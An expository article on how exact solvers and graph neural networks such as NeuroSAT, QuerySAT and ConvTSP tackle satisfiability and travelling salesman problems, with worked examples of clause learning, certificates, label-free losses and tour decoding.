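# Graph neural networks as solvers for the travelling salesman and satisfiability problems: how robust and reliable they are

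## What do exact solvers guarantee for the travelling salesman and satisfiability problems?

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The first problem arises in route planning and the second in chip design. In both, the number of candidate answers grows too fast with input size for anyone to check them all. Programmers have spent decades developing specialised solvers, and since 2015 researchers have also trained neural networks to produce answers directly. Many of these are graph neural networks (GNNs), in which the nodes of a graph repeatedly exchange messages with their neighbours. The standard for judging their reliability is the exact solver, a program that, given enough time, returns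 a correct answer and can prove it.

### The two problems in miniature

SAT solvers usually take a formula in conjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, give an example with three variables and six clauses:

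$$(\neg x_1 \vee x_3)\wedge(x_1 \vee \neg x_3)\wedge(\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2)\wedge(x_1 \vee x_2)\wedge(\neg x_2 \vee \neg x_3)\wedge(x_2 \vee x_3)$$

Taken in pairs, the clauses require $x_1$ and $x_3$ to be equal, $x_1$ and $x_2$ to differ, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ to differ. Two assignments of $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ satisfy the formula, (true, false, true) and (false, true, false). If the last pair is replaced with $(x_2 \vee \neg x_3)\wedge(\neg x_2 \vee x_3)$, which requires $x_2$ and $x_3$ to be equal, no assignment satisfies the formula, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ would both have to equal $x_3$ and still differ from each other. A specific formula or a specific set of cities is called an *instance*.

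In the travelling salesman problem, four cities at the corners of a rectangle 3 km by 4 km have three possible round trips. The trip along the sides is 14 km long, and the other two, which each use both 5 km diagonals, are 16 and 18 km long. With $n$ cities there are $(n-1)!/2$ round trips, or about $6 \times 10^{16}$ for 20 cities.

Deciding a SAT instance means determining whether a satisfying assignment exists, while finding means producing one. For the travelling salesman problem, the decision version is whether a tour no longer than a given length $L$ exists. A program that always decides SAT correctly can also be used to find a satisfying assignment when there is one. The search sets $x_1$ to true, runs the program on the remaining formula, switches $x_1$ to false if the answer is no, and then does the same for $x_2$ and each later variable. This method relies on the program never being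 wrong, since one mistaken yes leaves the search with a formula that cannot be satisfied.

A decision problem belongs to the class NP if every yes answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size. It is NP-complete if every problem in NP also translates into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, the first problem known to be so. The decision version of the travelling salesman problem, with whole-number distances, is also NP-complete. Either all of the tens of thousands of NP-complete problems have a fast algorithm or none does, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The example formula above has only two literals per clause, and computers can solve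 all such formulas in polynomial time. Allowing three literals per clause, the case known as 3-SAT, makes the problem NP-complete.

### How exact solvers reach an answer

The dominant exact method for SAT is conflict-driven clause learning, the basis of the widely used solvers CaDiCaL and Kissat. Vanhove (2024), in *SAT solving using conflict-driven clause learning*, explains its parts, and the unsatisfiable formula above is small enough to work through them by hand. The solver first guesses a value, say $x_1$ = true. It then applies unit propagation, which means that whenever all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true. Here $(\neg x_1 \vee x_3)$ makes $x_3$ true and $(\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2)$ makes $x_2$ false. Both literals of $(x_2 \vee \neg x_3)$ are now false, which is a conflict. Conflict analysis finds the clauses that caused the conflict and combines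 them into a new clause, in this case $(\neg x_1)$. The solver adds this learned clause to the formula, undoes the guess and continues with $x_1$ = false. Propagation now makes $x_3$ false and $x_2$ true, which violates $(\neg x_2 \vee x_3)$. No guess is left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Practical solvers add rules for choosing the next variable, discarding old learned clauses and restarting the search. These rules can greatly change the running time, but they cannot change the answer, because every learned clause follows logically from the original formula. With them, solvers can handle some formulas with millions of variables, though performance depends on the formula's source. Clause learning does well on industrial instances, as Peltonen and Wattenhofer report, while look-ahead solvers, which test the consequences of a guess before committing to it, do better on random ones.

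Concorde, the best-known exact solver for the travelling salesman problem, uses branch-and-cut. It gives every pair of cities a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the road between them and 0 means that it does not. It then minimises the total length while requiring the numbers on each city's roads to add up to 2, since a tour enters and leaves every city once. Because the numbers may be fractions, this is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Every real tour meets the requirement, so the minimum is a *lower bound* on the length of the shortest tour. It is usually too low, because the solution may contain fractions or consist of separate loops. The solver therefore adds a cut, which is an inequality that all tours satisfy and the current solution violates, and solves the program again. For example, a cut may require at least two roads to connect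 a group of cities to the rest.

When cuts stop helping, the solver branches. It picks a road and creates two subproblems, one where the tour uses the road and one where it doesn't. Each subproblem has its own lower bound, and the solver drops any whose bound is at least the length of the best tour found so far. When no subproblems remain, that tour is the shortest. This can take a lot of computation. In 2006, Concorde's developers proved that a tour through 85,900 points was optimal. A heuristic had already found the tour, but the proof took about 136 years of processor time.

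A *heuristic* is a method that usually finds good answers but proves nothing about them. LKH-3, a program by Keld Helsgaun, starts from some tour, removes a few roads, reconnects the pieces in a shorter way and repeats. On the small rectangle, replacing the two diagonals of the 16 km tour with the two 4 km sides gives the 14 km tour in one step. Similarly, local search for SAT starts from an arbitrary assignment, then repeatedly picks a violated clause and flips one of its variables. It may find a satisfying assignment, but if it doesn't, the formula may be unsatisfiable or the search may have missed a solution.

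People use heuristics for large instances. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of real and very large instances, uses the strongest existing solver for each of its eight problems. For tours of up to ten million cities, that solver is the heuristic LKH-3. Many of the benchmark's hard instances have no known optimum.

### Certificates, and how far a tour is from the shortest

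A *certificate* is evidence that lets anyone check an answer without trusting the program that produced it. For a satisfiable formula, the certificate is the satisfying assignment. The check takes one pass through the clauses and is the same whether an exact solver, a heuristic or a neural network proposed the assignment.

Evidence of unsatisfiability has to rule out all $2^n$ assignments, and it is usually a chain of small inferences. The *resolution* rule takes two clauses that contain the same variable with opposite signs and derives one clause with the remaining literals of both. In the example, two such steps give $(\neg x_1)$, two more give $(x_1)$, and a fifth combines these into the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Clause-learning solvers can write out their learned clauses as a proof of this kind that a separate checker can verify.

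A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable can be very long. The formulas stating that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes with no hole shared are obviously unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of this is exponentially long in $n$. Plain clause learning produces only resolution proofs, so it needs exponential time on these formulas. Stronger proof systems have short proofs that they are unsatisfiable, but nobody knows a system in which every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof, and most theorists doubt that one exists. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples with a SAT solver, and their proof filled about 200 terabytes.

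The travelling salesman problem has the same asymmetry. Adding up the roads in a tour quickly shows that a tour of that length exists, but proving that no tour is shorter requires a lower bound equal to that length. The rectangle has an easy one because the two shortest roads at every corner measure 3 and 4 km, so no tour can be shorter than $4 \times 7 / 2 = 14$ km. On larger instances, simple bounds of this kind fall short of the best tour's length, and most of the computation in branch-and-cut goes into closing the gap.

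For a tour of length $L$ and a shortest tour of length $L^*$, the *optimality gap* measures what a non-optimal answer costs:

$$\text{gap} = 100\% \times \frac{L - L^*}{L^*}$$

The 16 km tour has a gap of $100\% \times 2/14 \approx 14.3\%$. Feng and colleagues instead use a "primal gap", which divides the difference by the longer of the two lengths and so never exceeds 100%. For the same tour it is 12.5%, and for a tour twice as long as the optimum it is 50% instead of 100%. When the optimum is unknown, researchers use the best known tour in its place, so the true gap may be larger than the reported one.

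If an exact solver stops before proving a tour optimal, its lower bound still limits how much longer that tour can be than the shortest one. If it stops with a 16 km tour and a lower bound of 13 km, the tour is at most $3/13$, or about 23%, longer than the shortest. A SAT solver that runs out of time gives no such partial guarantee and reports "unknown".

### What is known about the worst case

Exact solvers guarantee a correct answer but give no useful bound on running time. Trying all assignments of a SAT formula with $n$ variables takes $2^n$ steps. John D. Cook (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published a branching algorithm for 3-SAT in 1985 that needs time proportional to the formula's length times $\varphi^n$, where $\varphi \approx 1.618$ is the golden ratio. For 100 variables, this reduces the exponential factor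 from about $10^{30}$ to $8 \times 10^{20}$, which is still impractical. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that algorithms could only reduce the constant in the exponent. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some constant $c > 0$, every 3-SAT algorithm needs $2^{cn}$ time in the worst case.

The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced the refutation in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with an independent refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. According to Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*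 (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, for any fixed limit on clause length. It even counts the satisfying assignments.

For practical solving, this changes nothing. The factor that multiplies $n$ in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. Ignoring hidden constants and taking logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 at 65,536 variables, which is no saving, and is still $3/4$ at $2^{64}$ variables. Using the paper's actual constants, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien shows in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula of that size. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm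 will ever beat clause learning in practice. Szeider's arithmetic strongly supports this prediction for the algorithm as it stands.

The travelling salesman problem does not benefit either. Its best exact algorithms still take roughly $2^n$ time in the worst case, because translating a tour instance into 3-SAT increases the number of variables so much that the saving is lost. A large body of theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem needs that much time" has lost its support, though the conclusions may still be true. P versus NP, the question of whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, remained open in early December 2026.

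### Why people train networks for this

A GNN takes the instance as a graph: cities joined by roads, or literals joined to the clauses that contain them. Each node $v$ starts with a list of numbers $s_v^0$, its state. In round $\ell$ it collects the states of its neighbours $N(v)$ and updates its own, which Peltonen and Wattenhofer write as

$$a_v^{\ell} = \mathrm{agg}\big(\{\!\{\, s_w^{\ell-1} : w \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\big), \qquad s_v^{\ell} = \mathrm{upd}\big(s_v^{\ell-1}, a_v^{\ell}\big)$$

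The double braces mark a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain repeats. The function agg is typically a sum, and upd is a small neural network with trained weights. All nodes share these two functions, so one trained network can run on graphs of any size. After $L$ rounds, a node's state can depend on everything within $L$ steps of it. A final stage, *decoding*, turns the states into a tour or a truth assignment. Networks that let every city attend to every other city are the special case where all cities are neighbours.

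The literature repeatedly gives two reasons for using neural networks as solvers. The first is speed. Training takes a lot of computation, but each new instance then needs only a fixed amount of arithmetic, and graphics processors can handle many instances in parallel. The second is that the network learns its rules from data. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that designing a good heuristic by hand takes expertise and a lot of trial and error. A heuristic designed for one family of instances may also do poorly on the next. For SAT, these benefits are still some way off. Peltonen and Wattenhofer describe networks that solve formulas on their own as "mostly of methodological interest" and impractical for large instances.

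By the terms above, such a network is a heuristic, and Ba and colleagues classify the routing networks that way. A satisfying assignment from a GNN is as good as one from Kissat, since anyone can check it. But a GNN provides no proof when it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, and no lower bound for the tours it finds. A network with a fixed number of rounds does only a polynomial amount of work, so unless P = NP it must answer some instances wrongly. This argument doesn't show how common those instances are. Computational Complexity allows for the possibility that P and NP differ while SAT solvers and neural networks still work well on the problems people care about.

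## How does a graph neural network solve a satisfiability problem?

A GNN computes on a graph, so the first step is to turn the formula into one. Take this formula, with three variables and two clauses, $c_1$ and $c_2$:

$$\underbrace{(x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \neg x_3)}_{c_1}\wedge\underbrace{(x_1 \vee x_3)}_{c_2}$$

Its *literal-clause graph* has eight nodes, six for the literals and two for the clauses. Each clause links to every literal it contains, so $c_1$ links to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\neg x_3$, while $c_2$ links to $x_1$ and $x_3$. Most SAT networks add a second type of link, between each literal and its negation.

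The graph needs negation links because its nodes carry no names. Renaming variables doesn't change whether a formula is satisfiable, so the network receives only the pattern of links. Peltonen and Wattenhofer point out that without negation links, this pattern loses information. For example, $(x_1)\wedge(\neg x_1)$ is unsatisfiable and $(x_1)\wedge(x_2)$ is satisfiable, but without negation links both graphs have two clauses, each attached to its own literal. With the links, the graph determines the formula except for the names of its variables.

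### One round of messages

In each round, information moves from the literals to the clauses and then back. A toy version with whole numbers shows the pattern. Every literal starts with the state 1. Each clause adds up the states of its literals, which gives 3 for $c_1$ and 2 for $c_2$. Each literal then replaces its state with the sum over the clauses that contain it:

| Literal | Clauses containing it | New state |
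|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $c_1$, $c_2$ | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| $\neg x_1$ | none | 0 |
| $x_2$ | $c_1$ | 3 |
| $\neg x_2$ | none | 0 |
| $x_3$ | $c_2$ | 2 |
| $\neg x_3$ | $c_1$ | 3 |

The literal $x_1$ ends up with the highest state because it occurs in both clauses, and setting $x_1$ to true satisfies the formula. The negation links have not yet helped distinguish the literals, since every literal sent the same 1 along them. In the second round they do, because $\neg x_1$ receives a 5 from $x_1$. Clause $c_1$ now adds up 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, and the 5 already includes the contribution of $c_2$, so $x_2$ receives information about a clause three links away.

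In a real network the states are lists of numbers, and small trained networks transform the messages before the sum.

### NeuroSAT: learning from one bit per formula

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues built the first well-known network of this kind, NeuroSAT, in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018). All literals start with the same learned list of 128 numbers and all clauses with a second one, so the output cannot depend on the order of the variables or on which of a variable's two literals is negated.

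If $s_u^t$ is the state of literal $u$ after $t$ rounds, $\bar u$ its negation and $s_c^t$ the state of clause $c$, one round consists of two updates:

$$s_c^{t+1} = \mathrm{LSTM}_C\Big(s_c^{t},\ \sum_{u \in c} \mathrm{msg}_L(s_u^{t})\Big)$$

$$s_u^{t+1} = \mathrm{LSTM}_L\Big(s_u^{t},\ s_{\bar u}^{t},\ \sum_{c \ni u} \mathrm{msg}_C(s_c^{t+1})\Big)$$

The two msg functions are small neural networks. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a trained unit that keeps a memory from one round to the next. The weights are the same in every round, so the number of rounds can be changed after training.

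After the last round, a third small network turns each literal's state into a single number, its vote. The average $y$ of the $2n$ votes gives the estimated probability that the formula is satisfiable, $p = 1/(1+e^{-y})$. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce $-\log p$ on satisfiable formulas and $-\log(1-p)$ on unsatisfiable ones. The only label for each formula is whether it is satisfiable, and the network never receives a satisfying assignment during training.

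The training data must prevent shortcuts. If unsatisfiable formulas had more clauses, for instance, a network could reach high accuracy by counting clauses. Selsam and colleagues therefore generated formulas in nearly identical pairs. Their generator, SR($n$), builds a formula one clause at a time. For each clause, it picks a few of the $n$ variables at random, a little over four on average, and negates each with probability one half. It runs an exact solver after adding each clause and stops when the formula becomes unsatisfiable. This formula is the unsatisfiable member of the pair, and negating one literal in its last clause gives the satisfiable member.

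This last step always works. Suppose the first three clauses are $(x_1 \vee x_2)$, $(x_1 \vee \neg x_2)$ and $(\neg x_1 \vee x_2)$, which are all satisfied only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true. Adding $(\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2)$ makes the formula unsatisfiable, because both of its literals are false under that assignment. Negating either literal makes it true, so the old assignment satisfies the changed formula. In pairs with 40 variables, the two formulas differ in one of roughly a thousand literal occurrences.

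Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of such formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using 26 rounds. On new formulas with 40 variables, it classified 85% correctly, including 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones. At these rates, on 100 formulas of each kind, it would answer "satisfiable" 77 times and be wrong 4 times, and it would answer "unsatisfiable" 123 times and be wrong 27 times, or 22% of the time.

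For several rounds, nearly all literals vote weakly for "unsatisfiable". On a satisfiable formula that the network gets right, the votes then switch within a few rounds to a confident "satisfiable" and stay there. On other formulas, the votes stay weakly "unsatisfiable". An answer of "unsatisfiable" therefore means little more than that the votes have not switched yet.

The switch happens at about the time the network finds a satisfying assignment, when the literal states separate into two clusters, one for the literals that are true in the assignment and one for those that are false. To read out the assignment, Selsam and colleagues computed the centres of the two clusters and placed each variable's two literals in opposite clusters, whichever way fitted better. The clusters are not labelled "true" and "false", so the researchers tried both possibilities. This gave a satisfying assignment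 for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, nearly as many as the network had classified correctly.

Running more rounds helps on larger formulas. A formula with 200 variables has $2^{160}$ times as many possible assignments as one with 40. NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable 200-variable formulas in 26 rounds, and 25% with four times as many rounds. The same weights also worked on formulas that encode small graph problems, such as colouring a graph with few colours. After 512 rounds, Selsam and colleagues could read out assignments for 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas of this type. The graphs had only ten nodes on average, so the result is evidence that the learned procedure transfers to other kinds of problem, but not to any that are hard for a conventional solver.

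### QuerySAT: propose, score, revise

NeuroSAT finds assignments as a by-product. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (Ozolins, Freivalds and colleagues, 2021) introduces QuerySAT, a network trained to produce them directly. QuerySAT proposes an assignment, computes how well it satisfies each clause and uses the scores to revise the assignment.

For this to work, the score has to change smoothly with the proposal. QuerySAT gives each variable a value $x_i$ between 0 (false) and 1 (true) instead of a definite truth value. A literal $u$ then has a value $q_u$ as well, which is $x_i$ if $u$ is the variable $x_i$ itself and $1-x_i$ if $u$ is its negation. The score of clause $c$ is

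$$V_c(x) = 1 - \prod_{u \in c}(1-q_u)$$

This is the probability that the clause holds if each variable is independently true with probability $x_i$. The loss for the whole formula $\phi$ combines the scores of all clauses:

$$\mathcal{L}_\phi(x) = -\sum_{c \in \phi}\log V_c(x)$$

The loss is 0 when every clause is certain to hold and positive otherwise. It is a soft measure of unmet clauses, not a count, since a single clause that is certainly false makes it infinite. Multiplying the scores would also work in principle, but for a large formula the product of so many numbers below 1 is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, so Ozolins and colleagues use logarithms instead.

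In the example formula, setting all three variables to 0.5 gives scores of 0.875 for $c_1$ and 0.75 for $c_2$, and a loss of 0.42. The gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each variable, is about $-0.95$ for $x_1$, $-0.29$ for $x_2$ and $-0.38$ for $x_3$. Raising $x_1$ therefore reduces the loss fastest, and at $x_1 = 1$ the loss is 0 whatever the other two values are. Raising $x_3$ increases the score of $c_2$ but lowers that of $c_1$. The effect on $c_2$ is larger because $c_2$ is shorter and has fewer other ways to be true.

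Training needs no labels because the formula contains everything required to compute the loss. Producing labels would mean running a solver on every training formula, and a label would be misleading when a formula has several solutions. For example, $(x_1 \vee x_2)\wedge(\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2)$ requires the two variables to differ, so it has two solutions. If the label is always one of them, chosen arbitrarily, the network is penalized for finding the other. Its safest prediction is then 0.5 for both variables, which assigns neither variable a value. The loss of Ozolins and colleagues is 0 for either solution, and because it needs no label, the network can still compute it when solving new formulas.

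QuerySAT keeps a state for every variable and every clause. In each round, a small network turns each variable's state and some random numbers into a proposed value, called a query. The network then computes $V_c$ for every clause, updates the clause states with these scores, and sends the new states back to the variables along with the gradient. A final small network converts the variable states into an assignment, and the program stops as soon as the assignment satisfies the formula. QuerySAT makes up to 128 queries in parallel.

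Besides adding variety, the random numbers let the network distinguish literals that have identical surroundings in the graph. In the two-variable formula above, all four literals have identical surroundings, so if they start with identical states, they keep identical states in every round. NeuroSAT gives all literals the same initial state, so no assignment can be read from it for such a formula.

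The scores replace the messages that NeuroSAT sends from literals to clauses. Ozolins and colleagues proved that nothing is lost by this, as a single well-chosen query reveals the whole formula. Take $x_1 = 2/5$, $x_2 = 2/13$ and $x_3 = 2/19$, so that $1 - x_i$ is $3/5$, $11/13$ and $17/19$. Clause $c_1$ then scores

$$V_{c_1} = 1 - \frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{11}{13}\cdot\frac{2}{19} = 1 - \frac{66}{1235}$$

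The denominator factors into 5, 13 and 19, so all three variables occur in the clause. The numerator is divisible by 3 and 11 but not 17, so $x_3$ is negated. With many variables, this method needs more decimal places than computers normally store, so the real network makes many queries over many rounds.

Ozolins and colleagues trained QuerySAT with 32 rounds and then ran it for longer. They compared it with NeuroCore, a simplified version of NeuroSAT, which they trained with the same loss. All the formulas in the table are satisfiable, and the figures are the percentages solved. The random formulas used in training had at most 100 variables. In the last row, the task is to find 2 to 20 bits of a message from the output of SHA-1, a cryptographic function designed to be hard to invert.

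| Test formulas | QuerySAT, 32 rounds | QuerySAT, 512 rounds | QuerySAT, 4,096 rounds | NeuroCore, 4,096 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mixed clause lengths, up to 200 variables | 72.1 | 96.6 | 99.1 | 50.8 |
| Random 3-SAT, up to 405 variables | 61.9 | 88.2 | 93.3 | 57.6 |
| SHA-1 inversion | 33.3 | 46.6 | 46.5 | 0.2 |

Part of the gain from extra rounds comes from the stopping rule. The program checks the assignment after every round, so 4,096 rounds give it 4,096 chances to find a solution. This doesn't explain the advantage over NeuroCore, which had the same stopping rule. Adding only the queries and the gradient to NeuroCore raised its score from 61% to 75.5% on a harder set of random formulas. This suggests that the advantage comes from the feedback itself, although results varied by several points between training runs.

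### Training targets and newer designs

Whether to train without labels depends on how many solutions the formulas have. Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, retrained several networks under equal conditions. On SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables, NeuroSAT solved 88% when trained on known assignments and 80% with the label-free loss. On formulas that imitate the clustered structure of industrial ones, it solved 0.3% when trained on known assignments and 89% with the label-free loss. Li and colleagues attribute this reversal to the many solutions of such formulas. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, also found that NeuroSAT did much better without labels on random 3-SAT. They recommend setting the number of rounds at test time to twice the number of variables, so that the computation grows with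 the formula, but classical heuristics still solved more of their formulas.

Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, train a network on known satisfying assignments without penalising other correct ones. During training, a conventional solver finds the satisfying assignment closest to the network's current proposal, and that becomes the target. On formulas with 100 variables, this raised the share of satisfiable formulas solved from 47% to 60% when the network was trained only on satisfiable formulas. The method calls the solver for every training example at every step, which was too slow to carry out for one of their datasets.

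They also simplified the architecture. Their preferred graph has one node per variable instead of two and marks each link to a clause as positive or negative, so it needs no negation links. With a plain recurrent unit in place of the LSTM, this version solved 69% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, compared with 49% for the literal-clause graph. It had this advantage only when trained on known assignments, and the two graphs performed almost equally well with the label-free loss.

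Another variant turns the network into a *diffusion model*, a type of model that learns to remove noise. It starts from a random assignment, predicts a satisfying one, randomises part of the prediction and repeats. Mojžíšek and colleagues showed that this amounts to running the ordinary network and rounding its states to true or false every so often. For the same total computation, adding message rounds helped more than adding denoising steps. Combining the diffusion model with unit propagation and backtracking, both borrowed from exact solvers, increased accuracy on 100-variable formulas from 73% to 84%.

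Another recent design, SAT-GATv2 (Chang and Liu, 2025), adds attention to NeuroSAT's messages. For each node, the network calculates a weight for every neighbour and uses these weights in the sum, so some neighbours count more than others. Chang and Liu still train it on one bit per formula. On SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables, they report an accuracy of 96.0% for SAT-GATv2 and 50.2% for NeuroSAT, which is no better than a coin toss. NeuroSAT can do much better, since it also reached 96.0% when Li and colleagues trained it on far more formulas of the same type and size. On random 3-SAT formulas, SAT-GATv2's advantage was only one to four percentage points. The published results for SAT-GATv2 cover only yes-or-no answers, without assignments that could confirm them.

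Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025), in *MILP-SAT-GNN*, convert the formula into an integer program, a set of linear inequalities over whole numbers, before building the graph. In the standard translation, $(x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \neg x_3)$ becomes $x_1 + x_2 + (1 - x_3) \geq 1$, where each variable is 0 or 1. The coefficients 1, 1 and $-1$ become weights on the links, so the graph closely resembles the one with positive and negative links that Mojžíšek and colleagues use. This conversion allows techniques developed for integer programs to be applied to SAT.

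### What each answer is worth

In all these designs, a bad network can waste time but can't cause a wrong "satisfiable" answer, but only if the program reads out an assignment and checks it against the formula. NeuroSAT's vote alone was wrong on 4% of unsatisfiable formulas, and this check would have caught every one of those errors.

An answer of "unsatisfiable" cannot be checked this way. QuerySAT never gives that answer, and on an unsatisfiable formula it would run forever without a limit on the number of rounds. Mojžíšek and colleagues count a formula as unsatisfiable when the network finds no assignment in the allowed rounds. Under this rule, every unsatisfiable formula is classified correctly, which inflates the accuracy figures. Their network trained on formulas with up to 40 variables had a "decision accuracy" of 51.5% on formulas with 400 variables, where always answering "unsatisfiable"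 would have scored 50%. It solved only 3% of the satisfiable formulas.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, argue that this limitation comes from the architecture rather than the training. Exact solvers change the formula while they work, simplifying it after every guess and adding new clauses through clause learning. A standard GNN cannot reproduce this process step by step because it passes messages on the same graph in every round, with the same neighbours for every literal.

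Chen and Yang argue that such a network can instead imitate WalkSAT, a local search heuristic. In their construction, violated clauses have the state zero, the literals in them receive random messages, and the literal with the largest message swaps states with its negation. A network that worked this way could never show that a formula has no solution. The construction also has a gap, because finding the largest message requires a comparison across the entire formula, but in their definition of a GNN a literal receives messages only from its clauses and its negation.

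The first half of the argument is also weaker than it looks, because a network doesn't have to copy a solver's steps to reach the same conclusion. It could in principle record in a clause's state that the clause no longer matters. Adding new clauses is harder because they would need new nodes, and Chen and Yang don't analyse networks whose graph changes during the computation. They say they have not proved that GNNs cannot establish unsatisfiability, and they call this an open issue.

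Later experiments mostly support their account of what trained networks do. Li and colleagues tracked the assignments implied by each round and found that the networks change many variables at first, quickly reduce the number of violated clauses and then settle, sometimes on an assignment that still violates a few. This resembles greedy local search. Li and colleagues also tested for clause learning by giving the networks formulas to which a solver had already added its learned clauses. A backtracking solver needs only a few steps on these, but networks trained on ordinary formulas did not handle them well.

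Formulas of the type "for every setting of these variables, some setting of the others works" are a harder test. To refute one, a solver has to find a setting of the first group that makes the remaining formula unsatisfiable. In *Graph Neural Reasoning for 2-Quantified Boolean Formula Solvers* (2019), networks trained on such formulas fitted the training examples well but did only slightly better than chance on new ones.

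A network can recognise some unsatisfiable formulas. Selsam and colleagues trained the NeuroSAT architecture on a dataset in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions, of three to nine clauses each, and it classified the test set with 100% accuracy. They believe that it memorised the three patterns. Still, the states of the literals in the contradiction formed their own cluster 98% of the time, so a conventional solver can use the cluster to decide where to look for a proof. A set of clauses that is unsatisfiable on its own is called an *unsatisfiable core*. The networks of Li and colleagues identified the variables in these cores with an accuracy of 83% to nearly 100%, depending on the type of formula. *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026) presents a network designed to predict cores.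 The network represents each clause as a single link that joins all of its literals, and it explicitly models the opposition between a variable's two literals. A predicted core is only a hint, and an exact solver still has to derive the contradiction.

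## How does a graph neural network produce a tour?

In the travelling salesman problem, every order of the cities is a valid tour, so a network can always produce one and the goal is to make it short, whereas in satisfiability the difficulty is finding any valid answer. The graph is also simpler than a formula's, with a road between every pair of cities. Some networks score all the roads at once, some choose the cities one after another, and some start from a random set of roads and repeatedly correct it.

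### Scoring every road

Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019), in *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem*, built a network known as ConvTSP. For every pair of cities, it estimates the probability that the shortest tour uses the road between them. Each city $i$ starts with a state $x_i$ computed from its coordinates. Each road also has a state, $e_{ij}$, computed from its length and from whether the two cities are near neighbours. In each of 30 rounds, both are updated:

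$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \phi\Big(W_1 x_i + \sum_{j}\eta_{ij}\odot W_2 x_j\Big),\qquad e_{ij} \leftarrow e_{ij} + \phi\big(W_3 e_{ij} + W_4 x_i + W_5 x_j\big)$$

The matrices $W$ hold the trained weights, and $\phi$ rescales its input and sets negative numbers to zero. The gate $\eta_{ij}$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the road's state. It controls how much of city $j$'s message reaches city $i$. After the last round, a small network turns each road's state into a probability, and the table of these probabilities is called a *heatmap*.

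Joshi and colleagues trained separate networks for 20, 50 and 100 cities, each on a million random instances that Concorde had solved. Training raises the scores of roads in Concorde's tour and lowers the others. With 100 cities, the tour uses only 100 of 4,950 roads, so a network that scored every road near zero would classify 98% of them correctly. To discourage this, the training loss gives roads in the tour about 49 times as much weight as the others.

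Selecting every road with a high score usually doesn't give a tour, because some cities end up with one road or three. Decoding has to resolve these conflicts. The simplest method, greedy decoding, starts at one city, follows the highest-scoring road to an unvisited city, and repeats until it has visited every city.

Suppose five cities lie at A (0, 0), B (7, 0), C (7, 12), D (0, 12) and E (16, 0), in kilometres. The shortest tour is A–B–E–C–D–A, which is 50 km long. Suppose also that a network produces these scores:

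| Road | Length (km) | In the shortest tour? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 7 | yes | 0.95 |
| C–D | 7 | yes | 0.92 |
| A–D | 12 | yes | 0.90 |
| C–E | 15 | yes | 0.80 |
| B–C | 12 | no | 0.70 |
| B–E | 9 | yes | 0.60 |
| A–C | 13.9 | no | 0.05 |
| D–E | 20 | no | 0.05 |
| B–D | 13.9 | no | 0.03 |
| A–E | 16 | no | 0.02 |

The only serious error is the score of B–C. Greedy decoding from A goes to B and then to C, because 0.70 is more than 0.60. From C it goes to D, which leaves only E, so the tour has to take the 20 km road D–E and the 16 km road E–A, even though the network gave both very low scores. The tour is 62 km long, a gap of 24%.

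*Beam search* reduces this problem by keeping several partial tours, ranked by the product of their scores. Keeping two is enough here, because the search retains A–D–C–E alongside A–B–C–D, and A–D–C–E leads to the 50 km tour.

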